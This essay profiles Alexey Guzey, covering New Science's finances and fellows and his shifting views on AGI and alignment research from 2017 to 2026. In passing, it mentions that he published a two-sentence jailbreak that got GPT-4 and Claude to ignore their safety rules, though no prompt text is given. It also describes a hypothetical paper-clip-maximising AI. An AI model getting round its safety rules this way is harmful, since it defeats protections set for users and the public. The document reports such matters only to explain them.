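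He proposed giving the work to teams of professional engineers in new kinds of organisation. Some would be private versions of ARPA, the American defence research agency. Others would be focused research organisations, which work like start-ups but build tools for science instead of products for sale. Adam Marblestone, a member of New Science's board, had helped to invent the second model and was running an organisation to promote it. New Science therefore had a connection to one of the solutions recommended in the proposal it published, though this does not make the proposal wrong.

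### The money

American charities report their finances each year to the Internal Revenue Service on Form 990. Grantable gives these totals for New Science:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Assets at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | $1,584,875 | $177,708 | $1,227,541 |
| 2022 | $793,401 | $1,240,609 | $933,112 |
| 2023 | $34,915 | $898,910 | $69,656 |
| 2024 | $100,000 | $152,348 | $17,846 |

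New Science had a good year for fundraising in 2022, although its revenue figure doesn't show it. Cause IQ lists contributions of $1,325,938 and a loss of $532,537 on the sale of assets, which leaves the $793,401 in the table. Give Freely's *New Science Research Inc* adds gross receipts of $1,528,988, which include the proceeds of a sale before subtracting the cost of the assets. New Science therefore appears to have received about $203,000 for assets that it had valued at about $736,000. The three sites do not identify the assets. The loss was slightly larger than that year's seven fellowship grants combined.

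Even so, New Science ended 2022 with more than $900,000. In 2023, contributions fell to $33,533, about a fortieth of the previous year's total, while spending stayed close to $900,000. Cause IQ also lists a $647,000 grant from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate part of their wealth, but does not give the year. If the grant belongs to 2022, it made up almost half of that year's contributions, and losing one or two donors of that size would be enough to cause the drop. The accounts do not show why the donations stopped. Guzey was turning his attention to AI in this period, which could have been a cause of the decline, a consequence of it, or neither.

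New Science had five employees in 2022 and paid Guzey $108,979 that year. By 2024 he was working on it five hours a week without pay. New Science published eight posts in its Substack newsletter in August and September 2022, then none until February 2024.

The fellowships continued on a smaller scale. The home page lists ten grantees for 2023 and eleven fellows for 2024. Grantable shows no grants in either year, probably because small charities can file a shorter form with less detail. Even if all of the 2024 spending had gone to that year's fellows, they would have received less than $14,000 each on average. The range of subjects also widened, with four of the 2023 grantees working on AI and two of the 2024 fellows studying history.

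The Atlantic's profile also covered the Arc Institute and the biotechnology company Arcadia Science, which each started with about $500 million. New Science took in roughly $2.9 million in contributions and other income in its first two years, before the loss on assets. The magazine expected some of the new ventures to fail but thought that even failures would provide data on how to organise research. It also acknowledged that some fields may require long training, an objection that matters for New Science because Guzey told the magazine he might fund "a really talented undergraduate". The article appeared in January 2022, before the first group of fellows had arrived, so it is evidence of the interest New Science attracted but not of its results.

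### The 2025 fellows and the careers of earlier ones

In its update for 2025, New Science announced six fellows. Maggie Li, an undergraduate in Toronto, works on tissue engineering, and Lev Chizhov, an undergraduate at the École Polytechnique in France, works on technology for the brain. The other four are independent researchers: Kiran Kling in climate engineering, Kyrylo Kalashnikov in biology, physics and AI, Ryan Hassan in the philosophy of science and technology, and the writer Suntzoogway in applied moral philosophy. Guzey (2025), in *2025 updates*, names all of them except Suntzoogway. By then he was working at OpenAI, and he invited donations to New Science for 2026. As of September 2026, the latest accounts on Grantable were for 2024, so the cost of the 2025 programme is unknown.

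The same update lists five people New Science had supported earlier. Adam Green founded Markov Bio, and Isaak Freeman founded Axonic after graduate study at MIT. Diana Leung became a researcher at the Arc Institute. Julie Chen became a graduate student at Rockefeller University and won a Hertz Fellowship. Strandberg became a graduate student at Harvard.

These are impressive careers, but New Science chose people because they already seemed exceptional, and many of them would probably have done well anyway. Chen was at Stanford before she became a fellow. The five were also picked from more than 35 earlier fellows and grantees after their successes were known. A fair test would compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, or fellows could be chosen by lottery from the finalists. Guzey had recommended such randomised trials to other funders in 2019.

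Strandberg's case is the best evidence that the money mattered, at least in the short run, because Garner had made outside funding a condition of the work. It gives less support to the larger plan. New Science announced his grant as the first in a line of support for "brilliant scientists who are unlikely to fit in academia long-term", but he, Chen and Freeman all went on to graduate school. New Science seems to have helped some young people do independent research early, but the network of institutes that would let them stay outside universities is still only a goal stated on its home page.

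## How he came to write about AI, 2017 to 2026

Guzey had tried to get into AI before he turned to biology. The fullest record is the timeline he published in August 2024. He had meant to write a piece called "why i no longer believe in AGI", but realised that he had changed his mind about five times and wrote the whole history instead. He wrote it during a sceptical period, so it may make his early doubts look wiser than they were. Its account from late 2022 onwards can be checked against essays and newsletters written at the time.

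### Decades away, 2017 to 2021

In 2017 Guzey wondered whether he could build a program that mastered the strategy game StarCraft 2 and then go on to AGI. He started a machine learning course at his university but soon dropped it, because he wanted to know how intelligence works and the course had him proving theorems about cross-entropy, a measure of how far a model's predictions are from the right answers. He also watched a full set of Caltech lectures and experimented with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. None of it looked to him like real learning. By mid-year he had concluded that AGI was decades away and would need unknown methods inspired by neuroscience. This belief helped turn him towards biology, but it rested more on an impression than an argument, since a method can produce a capable machine without resembling the brain.

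Guzey briefly became more optimistic in 2019, when OpenAI's program beat the best team at the video game Dota, and AlphaStar, from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat leading StarCraft 2 players. Then a long analysis of AlphaStar's games by Alex007, a Ukrainian mathematician and StarCraft broadcaster, persuaded him that AlphaStar won because it controlled its units faster and more precisely than people can, and that it had no deep grasp of strategy. In one game its units attacked rocks. Human players do this only by accident, but AlphaStar was first trained to imitate them, and it kept attacking rocks even after it moved on to training against itself.

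The rocks are good evidence that the network copied actions without any sense of their purpose. They are weaker evidence about its strategy, because training that rewards only winning does little to remove a habit that rarely causes a loss.

In 2020 a video by Yannic Kilcher about GPT-3, OpenAI's new large language model (LLM), strengthened his doubts. Kilcher argued that such models store their training text and blend pieces of it into fluent answers. The next year a friend kept asking Guzey why he bothered with the institutions of science when he could work on AI. Guzey dismissed the question but kept thinking about it. He asked Ed Boyden, the neuroscientist whose funding troubles he had described in 2019, whether brain research still made sense if neural networks were on track to reach AGI, and Boyden got angry.

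### The reversal of 2022

In August 2022 Guzey went to a futurist conference, where an AI researcher convinced him that most alignment research was very bad. Some attendees expected AGI within three to five years, and he no longer thought them entirely crazy. The same month he tried DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and felt that human artists and designers were finished. *Alexey Guzey*, an undated profile he wrote for the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, fits this period. In it he wrote that he was running New Science and spending his weekends tinkering with GPT-3.

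That autumn he worked on an experiment with Jacob Buckman, an AI researcher. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results against other rated players. Guzey and Buckman planned to train a neural network to play like people rated 1000, 1100 and 1200, and then ask it to play like someone rated 1300. The network could extend the pattern to this unseen level if it had learned what makes a chess player better, but not if it had merely learned three ways of playing. Guzey expected it to do this fairly well, and Buckman expected it to fail.

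Guzey left after a few weeks because friends who worked on alignment persuaded him it was wrong to do research that might make AI more capable. Buckman finished the project and published it. According to Guzey, the network did not generalise across ratings at all. He dismissed the result and decided only in 2024 that he should have taken it as support for his original doubts.

A different chess experiment limits how much anyone can conclude from Buckman's. *Transcendence*, a paper from the Kempner Institute, an AI research centre at Harvard, describes models trained on written records of games, without the rules, the state of the board or the players' ratings. Some models trained only on weak players' games played better than those players. A likely explanation is that different people make different mistakes, so a model that picks the most probable move avoids many of them. The work does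 not contradict Buckman's result, because nobody asked these models to play at a particular rating, but it does show that a network can outplay the people it imitates without having learned what a rating means.

In November, Guzey got access to an early version of GPT-4 and cried when he first used it. He became convinced that GPT-5 would be AGI and began to dismiss anyone who did not expect AGI soon. When Leopold Aschenbrenner, a friend who also wrote about AI risk, suggested a 20 per cent chance that AGI was not a coherent concept, Guzey thought it was the most ridiculous thing he had ever heard, though less than two years later his own view was close to it. A video by Robert Miles, about AI systems that learn a different goal from the one their designers intended, finally persuaded him that AI threatened human survival.

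In December he wrote down predictions, including that the world would be unrecognisable by 2031 and that he would use GPT-4 for at least 30 minutes a day. His median use was zero almost a year and a half after GPT-4's release.

Guzey published a parody that November, while he held this belief. In *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, he plays a commentator unimpressed by aircraft. The commentator argues that birds are the only known "general flight" machines and that planes can do almost nothing birds can. No plane has ever caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff, as an eagle can, or pushed a rival's eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick can. The commentator concludes that birds have little to fear for their jobs and can protect themselves further by investing in their children's education, and ends by doubting that aircraft could change war or travel.

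Guzey parodies the argument that AI will not matter much until it can do everything people do. His parody refutes it, because planes transformed war and travel without being able to hunt goats. But the parody does not show that AGI is near or that machines will take most jobs. Planes are still specialised, and the essay is equally consistent with his 2024 view that AI is an important technology but not a general replacement for people.

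GPT-3 wrote parts of the post through an interface that Guzey had built with Nate Sesti, and a note at the top warns that it may contain errors. One sentence wrongly limits birds to three wingbeats a second, when hummingbirds beat their wings many times faster. Guzey later noticed that GPT-3 had supplied only the funny nonsense in this and two other posts, and that it failed whenever he wanted help with something serious.

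### Alignment and OpenAI in 2023

By January 2023, Guzey had decided that OpenAI was going to be "the last company" and that he must join it to work on alignment. In April he made the case for the field in *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*. For years he had found alignment weird and stuck, with no clear problems to work on and leaders who were hostile to outsiders. He now argued that a record of failure is a poor guide to whether a field is about to work. Alchemy had looked hopeless in 1700, just as chemistry was growing out of it. People had failed to build flying machines for thousands of years before the Wright brothers succeeded, and most AI researchers had dismissed neural networks until computers became powerful enough to run large ones.

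Guzey chose these examples because they ended well, but many other fields that looked hopeless stayed that way. He partly concedes this by quoting the essayist Gwern on the researchers who had the same good idea too early and failed. The comparison with alchemy also partly works against him because, as he says, the chemists learned a great deal but did not turn random materials into gold. Alignment research could likewise become a respectable science without making powerful AI safe.

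His evidence that the change had begun was a single 2022 paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Collin Burns and colleagues. Guzey thought the key problem was how to evaluate an AI system when people cannot follow what it is doing. Burns and colleagues gave a model both possible answers to a yes-or-no question and looked for a pattern in its internal activity that treated the two as opposites, with probabilities of being true that added up to one. They could do this without using the correct answers. Guzey took this as a proof of concept that researchers could find out what a model "believes" even when they could not judge its answers.

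Later tests weakened that reading. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that many features besides truth satisfy the same condition, in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). When they added one of two irrelevant words to each example at random, the method often learned to detect the word instead of the true answer. The method finds the most prominent contrast inside the model, which may not be what the model treats as true.

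Guzey advised newcomers to stop reading the literature, set a timer for an hour and write down their own thoughts about alignment. He also mentioned jokingly that at 17 he tried to disprove a standard result about infinite series because he assumed that all mathematicians were wrong. The anecdote shows a drawback of his advice, since people who skip the literature can waste time on settled questions. He was more careful about his main claim, admitting that he did not know whether alignment was turning into chemistry at that moment.

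In May he published a two-sentence jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. By then he was at OpenAI. In his 2024 account, Guzey says that he spent a few months "hanging out" there in mid-2023 and "got kicked out in October", without giving a reason. He also writes that he could not work out how to join one of the AGI companies, which suggests that he was never on the staff. But in a later essay he describes the same event as "getting fired" and says that he afterwards got a job there "again", so his position in 2023 is unclear.

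While he was there, he could not get ChatGPT to follow simple instructions, such as to keep trying when it failed at a task. He came away feeling that LLMs did not understand what people were asking of them. He compared them to the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language. By August he could no longer imagine AI suddenly surpassing people, and he saw belief in AGI as something like a religion. By September, he says, he had lost all interest in working on alignment.

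That makes his next essay, *Is AI alignment on track?*, slightly odd. In it, published on 20 October, Guzey says he loves alignment and complains that researchers have benchmarks for what AI can do but none for how well aligned it is. He adds that people put the chance of AI destroying or permanently subjugating humanity anywhere from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent without a rigorous model behind any of the numbers, whereas physicists who feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere had at least done the calculation.

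He then compares ChatGPT with the "paper-clipper", an imaginary AI that wipes out humanity to make as many paper clips as possible. He credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on the dangers of AI. The paper-clipper pursues its goal without stopping and misunderstands what people want, whereas ChatGPT only pretended to have goals, stopped to ask for directions when it ran out of things to say, and understood people well enough to improve their prompts for them. Guzey adds that better models were helping with safety research, for instance when GPT-4 produced explanations of the inner workings of the much smaller GPT-2.

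He asks for numbers but offers a list of examples off the top of his head. The comparison is also based on the chatbots of 2023, and developers have since built agents that work for hours without asking for directions. In 2024, Guzey himself doubted the point about understanding. He suspected that LLMs understand human preferences less well than they appear to, because people do not put most of their preferences into words.

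The essay's most original argument is that a lack of alignment may be holding AI back. Guzey bases it on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and further training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Before this training, models rambled, invented things and ignored instructions, so few people had any use for them. Alignment researchers worried about human extinction developed RLHF, which made ChatGPT possible. If unreliability also keeps companies from letting AI act on its own, then further alignment progress will bring dangerous systems sooner, and he asks whether it is time to pause alignment research. He replies to the objection that RLHF is not real alignment by saying that, in that case, alignment researchers started a race and got no alignment in return.

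But he uses one word for two kinds of work: making a model do what its user asks, which helps to sell it, and finding out whether a very capable system can be trusted, which may delay its release if the answer is no. In April he had distinguished between the two, writing that RLHF would not be enough for AGI and that nobody knew how to evaluate an AI smarter than its makers.

### Scepticism in 2024

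By mid-2024, AI felt to Guzey like any other big technology. His change of mind was already visible that April, when he recommended *Why transformative AI is really, really hard to achieve* in his newsletter. The passage that Guzey (2024) quoted in *March 2024 updates* argues that regulation and slow physical processes will limit AI's effect on housing, energy, transport and healthcare, which together make up over a third of the American economy. He had heard many of the same points in January 2023 from Zhengdong Wang, who co-wrote the piece, and had decided never to speak to him again.

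Guzey gave the most weight to his own behaviour. He used GPT-4 constantly when he wrote code every day, and stopped using it altogether when he stopped coding. He concluded from this that LLMs are very useful for work that resembles their training data, such as programming and routine prose, but "not at all useful" for research, learning a subject deeply or serious writing. He began calling them "verbally fluent databases". He also collected simple questions that they got wrong, such as whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.9 and how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry".

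AI researchers attributed some of these failures to the way LLMs process text in chunks instead of single letters, which makes spelling questions unusually hard for them. Guzey thought this missed the point, since a system that fails in such ways is not doing anything people would call reasoning. He went further and argued that work on neural networks was not bringing AGI closer, except indirectly. His own habits can't support a conclusion that large, because they show only that one writer who had given up programming found little use for one generation of models.

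He also suggested that AI might slow science down. He thought cheap computing had already filled economics with regressions and crowded out deeper ideas, and that AI could do the same to other fields while drawing talented people away from basic research.

All this rested on Guzey's doubt that general intelligence exists. He defined intelligence as the ability to solve specific problems, which would make DeepMind's stated aim of "solving intelligence" meaningless. He published an objection from a fellow blogger, Alvaro De Menard, that people do things "hilariously far outside" anything evolution prepared them for. De Menard noted that humans evolved without mathematics, writing or rockets, yet some practise rocket science, and that he finds it perfectly natural to write code for machines invented very recently.

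In an appendix, Guzey gave three reasons to dismiss his views. He had done very little technical research in AI or any other field. He might have talked himself into scepticism to cope with being kicked out of OpenAI. He also dislikes work that other people could do, so he might have decided that AI was unpromising once it became too crowded for him to make a distinctive contribution.

### Believing again, from 2025

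Guzey soon came to accept the second of these reasons. In *Why I believe in AGI (again)*, written some time after April 2025, he says he shut the subject out because he had lost his place at OpenAI when he thought AI would transform or destroy the world within a few years. For most of 2024 he paid attention only to news that AI was failing. Late that year he began to suspect that this was why, and in January 2025 he took a job at OpenAI, partly to make sure he was over the loss. His belief in AGI returned while the company was paying him. At the end of 2025 he was working there on "Special Projects", writing code, doing research and thinking about the future of science.

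He now thought ChatGPT understood what it read. In September 2024 he had laughed at a post by the AI researcher François Fleuret about o1, an OpenAI model that had missed the trivial solution to a logic puzzle. In April 2025 he gave the puzzle to a newer model, o3, which made the same mistake. When he asked it to read the question more carefully, it answered correctly. This is weaker evidence than Guzey suggests, because his request also told the model that it had missed something. A better test was a set of difficult comprehension questions that someone had written about one of his essays. ChatGPT answered most of them correctly.

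He was struck by how differently he now read the same evidence. He had once taken the question about 9.11 and 9.9 as proof of stupidity, but now thought it lacked context, since 9.11 does come after 9.9 in software versions and book sections. A reader could fairly say that his interpretation had changed more than the facts, but he also reports that ChatGPT could now solve most of the tasks he had collected as failures.

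His second argument is about creativity. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times, and it won the game. Reinforcement learning makes such moves possible because the program can try things that no person has shown it. OpenAI and others had begun training LLMs the same way on mathematics and programming, and Guzey concluded that these models would make discoveries too. In 2019 he had drawn almost the opposite lesson from AlphaStar, which also learned partly by reinforcement.

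The new argument also went against his 2024 claim that LLMs were no use for research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked why models that had memorised nearly every known fact had not, as far as he knew, made a single discovery. A database would not be expected to make one either. In reply, Guzey quotes X. Dong of Nvidia on a model that, after reinforcement learning, made great progress on some problems it had previously failed to solve in any number of attempts. Dong's example counts against the comparison with a database, but it shows problem-solving rather than the discoveries Patel had asked about.

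He had not returned to everything he believed in 2022. He still thought AGI was not a very meaningful idea, and now thought it hardly mattered. He argued that revenue from AI products paid for more AI research, so progress would continue for as long as people found the products useful, but no longer, whatever they called the result. An anonymous reader objected that OpenAI was still losing money on many subscribers and investors were covering the cost. In November 2026 this essay was still at the top of the AI list on his website, where Guzey describes 2023 and 2024 as his time in "the intellectual wilderness".

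Guzey now objected to the concept of AGI because people define it by comparison with humans, who he said are not generally intelligent either. He cannot multiply two four-digit numbers in his head, and he thinks civilisation grew because people learned "a few things here and there" and copied one another. But De Menard had been talking about how many new things a person can learn, and someone can be able to learn many things while being bad at most of them. Whether an AI system could count as general therefore depends on whether the word refers to what it can already do or what it can learn.
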